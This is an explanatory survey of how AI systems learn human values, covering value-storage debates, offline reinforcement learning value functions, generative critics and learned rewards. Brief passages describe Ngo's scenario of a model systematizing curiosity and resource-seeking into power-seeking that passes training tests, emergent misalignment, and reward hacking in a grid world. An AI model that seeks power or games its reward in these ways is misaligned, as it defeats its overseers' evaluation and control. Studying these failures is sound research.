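*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is not a single concept. A person who sees an old friend may feel a warmth that soon fades, because the feeling doesn't bring back the patterns of being together that made up the friendship. If valuing a friendship includes habits and skills as well as a feeling, a description of that value leaves out part of what the person has stored.

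Other theories of value don't need language either. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, and these need not be verbal. In the framework of Rigoli's *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025), culture shapes people's values partly through imitation and learned associations with reward, both of which can happen without speech. Evidence that people get their values from their culture therefore doesn't by itself show that they get them through language.

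### Drives that remain active

Byrnes also disputed the idea that basic drives become inactive once people are fed and warm. In his view, impressing one's friends is as much a basic reward as eating when hungry. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, similarly argued that evolution had to promote reproduction as well as survival, so it probably gave people drives that stay active even when they are comfortable, such as the desire for status.

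Millidge accepted that status is rewarding in itself, but replied that people pursue it through concepts. They try to excel at whatever those around them admire, so the same drive leads to very different conduct in a monastery and on a trading floor. This reply keeps an important role for culture but gives up the idea that people's drives have almost no influence on them. The later talk moves closer to the critics' view by treating drives such as affection, curiosity and anger as the source of human values.

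Kulveit's second worry, set out in 2018 in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, was that an AI learning values from what people say may learn mainly which norms spread well. He reasoned that the part of the mind that talks also keeps track of social rules and justifies behavior to others. Millidge granted that verbal values can hijack deeper drives, but didn't think this was necessarily bad, since any commitment to an outside goal has to draw on some existing motivation.

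Kulveit (2018) argues that motivations are so entangled with beliefs that extending a person's motivations to situations outside their model of the world may be ill-defined. If so, there would be no correct answer in those situations, and no standard for comparing how different formats handle them.

The desire for status may be another value that extended well to new situations without being stored in words. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people now seek prestige through academic citations and on internet forums, and plan careers around it for decades. None of this existed when the drive evolved. The essay contrasts status with sexual attraction, where men respond to specific signs of fertility even after learning that a woman is infertile.

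One commenter replied that people may have come to seek certain things first and called them "status" afterwards. Learning that grooming marks status in some primates didn't make the commenter want to be groomed. If the objection is right, the drive for status only seems to have extended perfectly to new situations because people defined its target afterwards. Byrnes suggests a mechanism that fits both views. The reward begins with real encounters, in which other people feel good or bad about us, and spreads to situations with a similar meaning, such as online conversations. The brain's concepts would then determine how the drive extends, even though the drive didn't start as a concept.

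### Predicting one value from another

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that people care about far more outcomes than their behavior reveals. For example, he certainly wants to avoid a scorpion in his bedroom, but no one has seen him run from one because he has never had one there. An AI's model of his values can therefore fit all his observed behavior and still be wrong about outcomes he has never faced. He calls this the value generalization problem, and it gets worse as an AI becomes able to bring about more kinds of outcome.

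Statistics can help where there are many similar cases. Spotify uses the tastes of other listeners to predict which unfamiliar music someone will enjoy. But there is little data on highly personal situations, and none on outcomes that have never occurred.

De Font-Reaulx's solution relies on the reasons people have for their values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens health, and nearly everyone values health. In general, he writes the value of an outcome o as

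V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value the person places on o for its own sake. Each Impact term is the expected value connected with another outcome xᵢ if o happens, minus that value if o doesn't, both calculated from the person's own beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she rates having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. If she doesn't value the injection for its own sake, being vaccinated is worth −1 − (−3) = 2 to her. If she learns she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth 0.

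An AI that stored only the number 2 for "vaccinated" would keep recommending the vaccine to Miriam after she became immune. If it also stored that she values vaccination as a way to avoid flu, it would stop, and could predict that she would welcome another way to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx criticizes inverse reinforcement learning for tending to treat whatever a person chooses as rewarding in itself.

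The solution is incomplete because something still has to supply r(o). An AI that knows people dislike cuts can infer that they don't want broken glass on the floor, but not that one of the vases belonged to somebody's grandmother, or how much that matters to them. De Font-Reaulx also cites neuroscience to show that the brain calculates expected values. This supports the form of the equation, but not the idea that a few basic values explain most of the others.

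Values can also become independent of the reasons that produced them. Byrnes told Millidge that he probably came to value integrity because of social drives, but now feels some pull toward it even when nobody could find out. An AI that still treated his integrity as a means to approval would predict that he cheats when unobserved. Rigoli (2021) proposes that this process is normal, and that the brain infers rules that serve basic values in many contexts, which then become ultimate values that guide behavior whatever the context.

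De Font-Reaulx's argument supports storing values together with the connections between them, and he suggests using a network of causes and probabilities. Sentences can state the same connections ("she wants the vaccine because she fears the flu"), but the argument doesn't require them.

### Does learning values require a bottleneck?

If human values varied along thousands of independent dimensions, a learner might need an impossible number of examples. One argument is that values can therefore be learned only if they pass through a narrow channel. The older parts of the brain influence behavior through a limited number of signals, so they must compress complicated situations into a few dimensions. This compression would make values learnable, but it also loses information, which would explain why people's values look inconsistent.

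The argument takes its numbers from a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning from demonstrations. Their condition on the number of demonstrations, m, is

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/p)

where k is the number of features, ε the loss in value one is prepared to accept, γ the discount factor and p the accepted chance of failure. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations. Ten features require about 120 million, a reduction by a factor of nearly 180.

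Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail, so their result can't show that values with many dimensions are unlearnable. It also assumes that the learner knows the relevant features in advance. And it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the demonstrator in the same environment, not in new kinds of situations.

Some researchers see emergent misalignment as evidence that values are low-dimensional. In this effect, training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control the change. A critic replied that a model probably has very few directions for "elephant" too, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien with a single number. The direction works because the model has already learned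 about elephants. By the same reasoning, a model may need few examples to pick out its concept of goodness because pretraining has already built that concept from an enormous amount of text.

The hypothesis is testable. If about ten dimensions explain most of what people value, a model that learns from pairwise comparisons should improve quickly and then level off, after about 150 well-chosen comparisons by one estimate. Steady improvement over many thousands of comparisons would be evidence against the hypothesis. Neither result would show that values are stored in words, because the proposed bottleneck is in the brain's reward signals.

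### When simpler values replace specific ones

Millidge's critics asked where values come from. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way they can change later, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarianism is his clearest example. Its followers start with the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which gives them an answer in cases where those intuitions conflict or offer no guidance.

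Two pressures determine how far the process goes. Simplicity favors one broad value, while what Ngo calls conservatism favors keeping the existing values and goals. When simplicity is the stronger pressure, an existing value can be lost. For example, someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

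Suppose a single principle comes to cover nine of an agent's ten values. Keeping the tenth now adds unusual complexity because it needs a separate entry, so a further push for simplicity may remove it. A small penalty on large weights could similarly remove the cleaning robot's aversion to broken vases.

Ngo applies the idea to AI systems. A model that has learned to value obedience and human morality might systematize them into the goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. A model that has learned curiosity and a desire for more tools and resources might systematize them into the goal of gaining power. Both could behave acceptably in training. Ngo adds that unfamiliar situations may trigger the process, just as a politician may think seriously about how to use power only after winning it. In that case, a test on familiar situations would measure values that the agent will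 revise when it meets unfamiliar ones.

One commenter asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would replace them with a simpler value W that summarizes them. On this view, W is only a shorthand, and the agent should keep checking it against the originals. Ngo answered that the originals are often too vague to check against. Two moral rules may conflict with no procedure for choosing between them, and a broader principle supplies one while changing what the rules mean. Another commenter pointed out that people usually follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time. Ngo also notes that people rarely systematize their tastes in food, and expects that AI systems may systematize less than people do because they have more room to store exceptions.

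Putting values into words could make systematization more likely. A further comment suggested that people simplify their values because explicit reasoning requires them to define those values in symbols, and human symbolic reasoning can handle only so much detail. If so, a clearer written principle gives an answer in more new cases, but some of those answers override things its author cared about and never wrote down.

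### What would count against each claim

The claim that people can express their values in words has the most support. Values cards illustrate it, and Millidge's argument about teaching children gives a reason to expect it for shared moral values. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. That would make it more important that values can be put into words, but it doesn't show that words are enough. The claim would be doubtful if people agreed about new cases but no description, however long, let a competent outsider predict their judgments. The split verdicts that He and colleagues found on Anthropic's rules aren't a counterexample, because a fuller text might have settled them.

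Only Millidge's account supports storage in words, and Millidge gave up the literal version. The remaining version, in which language shapes the concepts that hold values, could still be wrong. If a person lost the use of language after a stroke but still judged unfamiliar moral cases as before, that would show that applying values doesn't require speech, though language might have formed the concepts earlier. A more direct test would be to repeatedly pair a neutral idea with an admired one, without any reward, and see whether people came to value the neutral idea more, as the account predicts. If they didn't, the account would lose its explanation of how values spread to new cases. If they did, experimenters would still need to compare the result with pairings of pictures or sounds, because association may work just as well without language.

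None of these arguments establishes that storing values in words makes them extend well. De Font-Reaulx's case depends on stored reasons, status may have extended without words, and Ngo describes how a broad principle can extend to everything and still discard something important. A fair test would give one model the same information about a person's values, once as sentences and once as ratings, and compare its predictions for new cases, using the same amount of computation each time. If the sentences gave no advantage, the claim would fail for that model. Experiments on inferring values from people's choices come close to this design.

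## Experiments on value functions in reinforcement learning

A value function usually learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training targets combine the latest reward with its own estimate for the next state. A wrong score for an unfamiliar action can therefore become part of the training target for a familiar one. Reward models don't have this risk because people supply their targets.

### How one overrated action spreads

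In Q-learning, the training target for taking action a in state s is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the cleaning robot learns from a fixed log of past runs. Entering a room earns no reward, and the log contains one way of cleaning the room, which is worth 10. A second way, also worth 10, never appears in the log, and the network scores it at 15. With γ at 0.99, the target for entering the room is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, when it should be 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. By overrating the unseen action by 5, the network comes to overrate the preceding state by 4.95. One step further back the error is 4.90, and it takes 69 steps to halve.

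Underestimates do less harm. If the network scored the unseen method at 5, the target would use the recorded method's 10 and be correct. When there are many unseen actions, the maximum tends to pick one with a large positive error, even if the errors average to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learning from a fixed log makes this worse, because the log may contain nothing about the action the maximum selects. A robot that could act would try the unseen method, receive 10 and correct its estimate.

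A table can make the same mistake, but its error comes from the default entry. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proved that tabular Q-learning on fixed data converges to the correct values for an altered task, in which any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial entry. With a default of 15, the robot's table overrates the preceding state by 4.95, just as the network does, but with a default of 0 it makes no error there. A designer can therefore prevent overrating by choosing a default that is low for the task. If every step gives a reward of −1, for example, 0 is an optimistic default.

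In a network, the error starts from extrapolation, and the extrapolated score can change during training. For example, in a task with no rewards, every true value is 0. Suppose a network with a single weight, w, gives a recorded action the score w, and that action leads to a state where an unseen action has the score 2w. If w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target for the recorded action is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Training raises w toward this target, which also raises the unseen action's score and so the target. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 50 updates the unseen action's score is above 200. A table that kept the unseen action at a default of 2 would settle at 1.98 for the recorded action.

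### Early work on learning from fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues found this kind of runaway growth in practice. They used a simulated one-legged robot and a standard algorithm that trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. One agent controlled the robot and learned from the results. A second agent learned from the same stream of data with the same algorithm, but never controlled the robot during training. It performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another test, an agent learned from an expert's data. It soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, because the critic overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task.

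Their remedy was to restrict the agent to actions similar to those in the data. They trained a separate network to propose such actions, and the agent took the one the critic scored highest. In every task they tried, this agent matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, also limited which actions could enter the target. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead lowers the scores of actions outside the data, so that the policy's expected value under the critic is no higher than its true value. The effect is roughly the same as using a low default value in a table.

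These methods protect the agent by keeping it away from unfamiliar actions. They don't help it tell a good unfamiliar action from a bad one, so the robot would also pass over a better way of cleaning the room if the log didn't contain it. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls extrapolation error on unseen actions the central challenge of learning from fixed data.

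### Errors that remain when the data cover everything

Bootstrapping also causes errors when no data are missing. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, collected up to a billion recorded steps for each of several simulated robot environments, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed goals that might have required generalization outside the data. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest, moving eight cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

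To find the cause, they used an artificial combination lock, a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. One network learned from one-step targets, and another learned from targets that summed 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. Both networks fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end.

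Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show why a good fit can hide a large error. Consider a fixed path of H steps with a known final value and no discounting. Let eₜ be the difference between the score at step t and its one-step target. The error in the value at step t is then exactly

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

If the path has 4,096 steps and each difference is 0.01 in the same direction, the first value is wrong by about 41. If the differences are still 0.01 in size but independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the training loss is the same, but the typical error is 0.01 × √4096, or 0.64.

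In the paper's own combination-lock experiment, the one-step error rose roughly a thousandfold as the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states. Independent differences of constant size would have raised it less than threefold, so the differences must also have become larger or more one-sided. With complete data, a table would eventually reduce every difference to zero because its entries are separate.

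Longer targets reduce the number of estimates in the chain, but they include the consequences of every recorded mistake in the steps they cover. The 64-step network's error rose sharply once the data contained some wrong actions. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues therefore extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, their method reached an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best conventional multi-step or one-step method. The check relies on the critic's ranking, so it can still fail when that ranking is wrong. Shortening the chain can also discard information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable,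 even with unlimited data.

### Reusing a representation in a new task

Even a perfect value function becomes outdated when the task changes, but the features it was built on may still be useful. Lehnert and Littman (2019) tested this in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* with two grid worlds of 100 cells each. An agent could move up, down, left or right unless a barrier blocked it, and it earned a reward for reaching certain cells. Task B had different rewards and transitions from Task A. They learned representations on Task A, froze them, and used them to find a policy for Task B from a limited set of recorded steps.

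They compared three agents:

| Representation | What it kept from Task A | Result on Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Nothing | Learned the task, but needed more data |
| Reward-predictive | Which cells lead to the same future rewards under any actions | Often found a near-optimal policy from little data |
| Value-predictive | Which cells had similar values under Task A's best policy | Almost always failed |

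A near-optimal policy reached the goal within 22 steps. Policies that missed this standard never reached it and ran into the limit of 5,000.

The value-predictive representation failed because it had merged cells that had similar optimal values in Task A but lay in different parts of the grid. An optimal value in Task A is the reward an agent can expect if it follows Task A's best policy after its next move. With a discount of 0.9, a cell 20 steps from a reward of 1 has a value of about 0.12, and a first step in the wrong direction lowers this only to about 0.10. Two distant corners can both have action values in this narrow range. In one version of the experiment, grouping the 100 cells into 50 by their Task A values put two corners of the grid in the same group.

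Those corners required different actions in Task B, but a policy that receives only the merged state has to treat them alike. More data from Task B can't fix this while the representation stays frozen. The value-predictive representation keeps only the distinctions that affected rewards under the old optimal policy.

A reward-predictive representation must meet a stricter condition, because it has to contain enough information to predict the expected rewards of any sequence of actions from any starting state. Merging cells in opposite corners would violate this condition, since the same moves lead to a reward from one and not from the other. The learned representation merged mostly neighboring cells, which approximately preserved the agent's location. The agent could then attach new rewards and transitions to the merged cells. In principle, merging cells in pairs halves the effective dimension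 whichever cells are paired, but the reduction is useful only if the merged cells also belong together in the new task.

The second experiment shows the limits of this kind of transfer. It used a lock with three dials of five digits each, giving 125 states. During training the right dial spun at random, so only the other two mattered and the states could be merged into 25. In the first test, the winning combination changed and the left dial turned the other way. An agent with the reward-predictive representation learned almost as fast as one told in advance to ignore the right dial, while the value-predictive representation slowed learning. In the second test, the middle dial spun at random and the right dial mattered. The reward-predictive representation did worse than a plain table because it had discarded the right dial's position.

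*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) repeated the test with neural networks that saw the lock as images of handwritten digits. A network that had first learned action values for the training lock did worse on new locks than one with random weights, because it began by repeating the old behavior and had to unlearn it. A frozen reward-predictive network with a new output layer learned faster than either. Unexpectedly, it also helped when a different dial was broken. The middle dial still mattered in that test, and once it was set correctly, the agent could succeed by turning one other dial repeatedly.

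The comparison in the second paper is less controlled than the one in the grid world, because the researchers froze the reward-predictive network while letting all the weights of the value network change. But in both papers, the reward-predictive and value-predictive representations were numerical, and the difference in transfer came mainly from what each representation had learned to predict. A comparison of formats therefore also has to keep the prediction target the same.

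### Critics that reason before they score

Value functions are also useful for training language models. A model attempting a mathematics problem usually receives one reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a partial solution is then the probability that this model will finish it correctly. A critic that estimates this probability can help identify which steps made a correct answer more or less likely.

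*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of critic. The usual kind reads the partial solution once and outputs a score through an added linear layer. The other is a generative critic, the value-function counterpart of a generative reward model. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10.

To measure the critics' accuracy separately from policy training, the researchers froze one actor, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and trained critics to predict its success. They tested the critics on 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems. The actor wrote 16 continuations of each partial solution, and the share that ended correctly served as the true value. The critics ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version ten times with different random seeds.

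The single-score critics had similar errors at every size, and their results varied widely between seeds. The generative critics had lower errors at every size, improved steadily as they grew, and varied much less. Bootstrapping can't explain the difference, because both kinds learned from the final outcomes of complete solutions, not from their own estimates of later steps.

#### The complexity argument

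Shan and colleagues explain the result with a theory of how much sequential work a value function may require. A Transformer produces each output in a fixed number of layers, so with limited numerical precision it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, those solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. The broader class P contains every problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, including problems where each step appears to depend on the one before.

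Guhao Feng and Han Zhong constructed decision problems in which computing the optimal values is as hard as any problem in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as theorists widely believe, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can compute all these values in a single pass. Widening the network lets it do more in parallel but adds no sequential steps. Writing out reasoning adds sequential steps because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. With a polynomial number of tokens, a Transformer can solve every problem in P.

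This argument fits the experimental results but doesn't establish their cause. It shows that some value functions are too hard to compute in a single pass, but not that predicting success in mathematics is one of them. It also describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it can't be used to predict the input size at which a real critic will fail. The critics in the experiment wrote about 300 tokens per judgment, which is far from unlimited reasoning.

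#### Accuracy on unfamiliar problems

The researchers then tested how critics trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, performed on three other sets. MATH500 contains easier mathematics problems, AIME24 contains harder competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The researchers' own rating of each shift is in brackets.

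| | DeepScaleR (none) | MATH500 (mild) | AIME24 (moderate) | GPQA (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of single-score critic | 0.0666 | 0.1311 | 0.0524 | 0.0583 |
| Error of generative critic | 0.0531 | 0.0796 | 0.0249 | 0.0300 |
| Reduction in error | 20.3% | 39.3% | 52.5% | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage more than doubled between the familiar problems and AIME24, then fell slightly on GPQA. Its absolute advantage was largest on MATH500, and on all three unfamiliar sets was two to four times as large as on familiar problems. The single-score critic's error was lower on AIME24 and GPQA than on the problems it had trained on. This doesn't necessarily mean it judged them well, because a critic that always guesses a value close to zero will have a small error on problems the actor nearly always fails. The percentages therefore support the claim that the generative critic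 generalizes better, but not that its advantage grows steadily as problems move further from the training distribution.

A ranking test on familiar material avoids the problem of constant guesses. Given eight possible next segments of a solution, the generative critic picked the best one 33.2% of the time and the single-score critic 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for random choice.

Better critics also modestly improved the trained actor. With the generative critic, the actor averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks in the one reported run. Three runs with the single-score critic gave 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%, which is 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points lower. The actor's update here depends on the final reward minus the critic's estimate, so a poor estimate makes the update noisier but doesn't change which answers earn a reward. In Q-learning, an overestimate can lead the agent to choose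 a worse action.

#### What else differed between the critics

The critics started from base models in the same family, so model family doesn't explain their differences, but several other things changed along with the format. For example, the generative critic was first trained on reasoning traces written by GPT-5. On familiar problems, this step lowered the error only slightly, from 0.056 to 0.051. GPT-5 itself had an error of 0.129 even with a description of the actor, so general ability was not enough to predict how often the actor would succeed.

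The critics also differed in that the generative critic's prompt described the actor. It gave the actor's size and average success rate, and told the critic to infer the actor's abilities from the partial solution. Removing the description raised the generative critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058. If these figures are comparable with the single-score critic's 0.0666, the description accounts for a little under half of the generative critic's advantage on familiar problems. The researchers didn't report either of these tests on unfamiliar problems, where the description might have a larger or smaller effect.

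The two critics also had different training objectives. The single-score critic learned by regression, which adjusted its output directly toward the observed result, while the generative critic learned by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the result and v is the critic's estimate. Both objectives favor accurate predictions, but they can lead to different solutions. The generative critic also used much more computation, which raised the total per training iteration to about 2.1 times that of standard training with a single-score critic.

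The experiment therefore gives good evidence for the whole generative method and weaker evidence for the textual format alone. Testing two more critics would help separate the causes. One would write its reasoning and then score through an added linear layer, and the other would give a number in text without reasoning first. If the first matched the generative critic and the second didn't, the advantage would come from the extra sequential computation rather than from expressing the verdict in words.

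## Experiments on learned rewards in small environments and robots

In a grid world or a simulated robot task, researchers usually write the true reward themselves, so they can compare it with a learned reward at any state, including states that never came up in training. These comparisons reveal errors that don't show in an agent's behavior.

### A learned reward that used a shortcut

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small grid world. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earned 1 for moving onto the block and 0 for any other move. Each training example paired images of the grid before and after an expert agent's move with the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. The network's predictions closely matched these labels.

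The researchers then measured how strongly each pixel affected the output. Applying the true rule requires the first image to locate the goal, because the agent covers the block in the second. But the network relied mainly on the second image. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This shortcut agrees with the true rule throughout training, where the block disappears from view only when the agent is standing on it.

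Tests with handmade images confirmed the guess. When the researchers removed the block from the grid, the network returned about 1 instead of 0. When they added a second block and the agent reached one of the two, the network returned about 0 instead of 1. With many blocks in view, it returned a large negative number. The error resembles the cleaning robot's confusion of dirt with noise, because in both cases two features always varied together in the training data.

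### Why the wrong reward still worked

Michaud and colleagues next built an environment with a goal block in each corner. The learned reward was wrong almost everywhere in this environment, yet agents trained on the learned reward collected nearly as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward.

This can happen because an agent's choices depend only on how its options compare. In the new environment, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal was therefore still the best option, and the small penalties elsewhere favored getting there quickly.

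A wrong reward can also work because the error concerns options the agent doesn't need. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

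The grid-world reward has a similar weakness. Michaud and colleagues describe an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would return 1, so the agent would seek out the object and earn no true reward. This is a simple form of the reward hacking that also occurs when developers train language models.

The researchers found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended most on the score display. When they hid the display, the reward predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on those predictions still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. A developer who knows which features a reward depends on therefore can't tell from that alone whether the agent will fail without them.

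### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect the best policy. One such difference is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. For example, a designer might add 1 to the robot's reward for each step toward the dirt and subtract 1 for each step away. Without discounting, a robot that walks in a circle gains no extra reward, because the additions and subtractions cancel.

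Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward function R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn at random. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

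D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. For rewards that depend only on the state, researchers often skip the adjustment and use the plain correlation.

The distance depends heavily on which states the comparison includes. The cleaning robot's fitted rule, R = d, matches the true reward on all three rated states, so the distance between them on those states is 0. Adding (5,3), the state with three broken vases, lowers the correlation to −0.48 and raises the distance to 0.86.

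Gleave and colleagues built a reward to expose this weakness. In a maze task, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and almost zero on an expert's transitions. On a mixture of the two, which reached the remote spot more often, the distance was 0.397. A policy trained on this reward scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

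Experiments in the same maze show that a learned reward can depend heavily on the policy trained with it. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The policies from its two versions scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the routes the original policies took and misleading elsewhere. Rewards fitted to numerical labels or to pairwise comparisons led to scores of −5.5 and −5.6, and they also worked when the researchers moved the wall. All of these rewards were fitted functions, so the difference came from the training method and its data.

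A small EPIC distance only loosely limits how much true reward an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on this loss, provided the comparison covers the transitions that both this policy and the best policy for the true reward make. With γ at 0.99, however, the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance, multiplied by the overall size of the reward and a factor for coverage. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that EPIC provides no bound under their own definition of worst-case loss, and propose measures that do. Unlike EPIC, those measures require knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. EPIC's first step can also be unreliable for learned rewards because it evaluates them on transitions outside their training data, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out.

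### Treating a written reward as evidence

The cleaning robot's rule stores a weight of zero for vases but doesn't record whether the data support it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does keep track of this. It treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

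The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in those environments. The probability that w is the true list of weights is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and β measures how competent the designer is. The term φ̃ lists the average features of the behavior that the written reward produces in the designer's environment, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done there.

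Suppose the designer wrote R = d while thinking of rooms without vases. The average number of broken vases in φ̃ is then zero, so the weight on vases, w₂, doesn't affect w·φ̃. It doesn't affect Z(w) either, because no behavior in those rooms could break a vase. The written reward therefore doesn't change the probabilities of different values of w₂.

Suppose w₂ is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, and the weight on dirt is known to be 1. The state (5,3) is then worth −1, 5 or 11. The average is 5, so a robot that maximizes the average still prefers (5,3) to (2,0), which is worth 2. Uncertainty changes the robot's behavior only if it plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot compares options by their worst case, which is −1 for (5,3) and 2 for (2,0), so it leaves the vases alone.

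The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target. Lava covered 5% of the test map, but the written reward didn't mention it. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while the uncertain robot mostly avoided it. The uncertain robot still mostly avoided lava when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square.

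In one version of the experiment, the written reward was a linear function of the raw measurements. In another, a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used those labels. Both robots did worse with the classifier, partly because it could label lava as a target.

The method also handles features that always varied together. If noise always equaled dirt removed in the designer's rooms, the robot treats every way of dividing the weight between them as a candidate. Removing five units of dirt while making five units of noise is worth 5 under every candidate, so the robot prefers it to making ten units of noise without cleaning, which has a worst-case value of 0.

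But caution also rules out good options. Quietly removing nine units of dirt also has a worst case of 0, because the designer might have wanted noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Suppose the new feature is lost coins rather than vases, and each recovered coin is really worth 2. Removing five units of dirt and recovering three coins has a true value of 11 but a worst case of −1, so the robot chooses a state worth 2 instead.

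The robot's caution depends on the initial range of weights. If the lowest possible weight is −2, the state (5,1) has a worst case of 3, and the robot correctly prefers it to (2,0). If −4 is also possible, the worst case is 1, and the robot wrongly rejects it. If the range includes no negative weights, the robot breaks the vases.

The encoding of a feature can also reverse a worst-case choice. Suppose the room has three vases and the robot counts intact ones instead of broken ones, with the same three possible weights. Leaving all the vases intact now has a worst case of 2 − 6 = −4, while breaking them all is worth 5 whatever the weight, so the robot would break them. Measuring each feature relative to the starting state restores the right choice. In tests, the best reference point was the average of the features seen in training.

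Inverse reward design, which uses no language model, keeps the linear format but stores many possible weights instead of one. This changes the representation, but the prior range of weights still determines what the robot does about vases, much as the default entry does in a table. The researchers expected robots to eventually need to ask the designer about uncertain features.

### Using an inferred intent to interpret new objects

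A robot shown how to pack a paintbrush for an art class may learn to pack paintbrushes, when the person wanted it to pack art supplies. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to supply information that the designer left out and extend the robot's learned reward to new objects.

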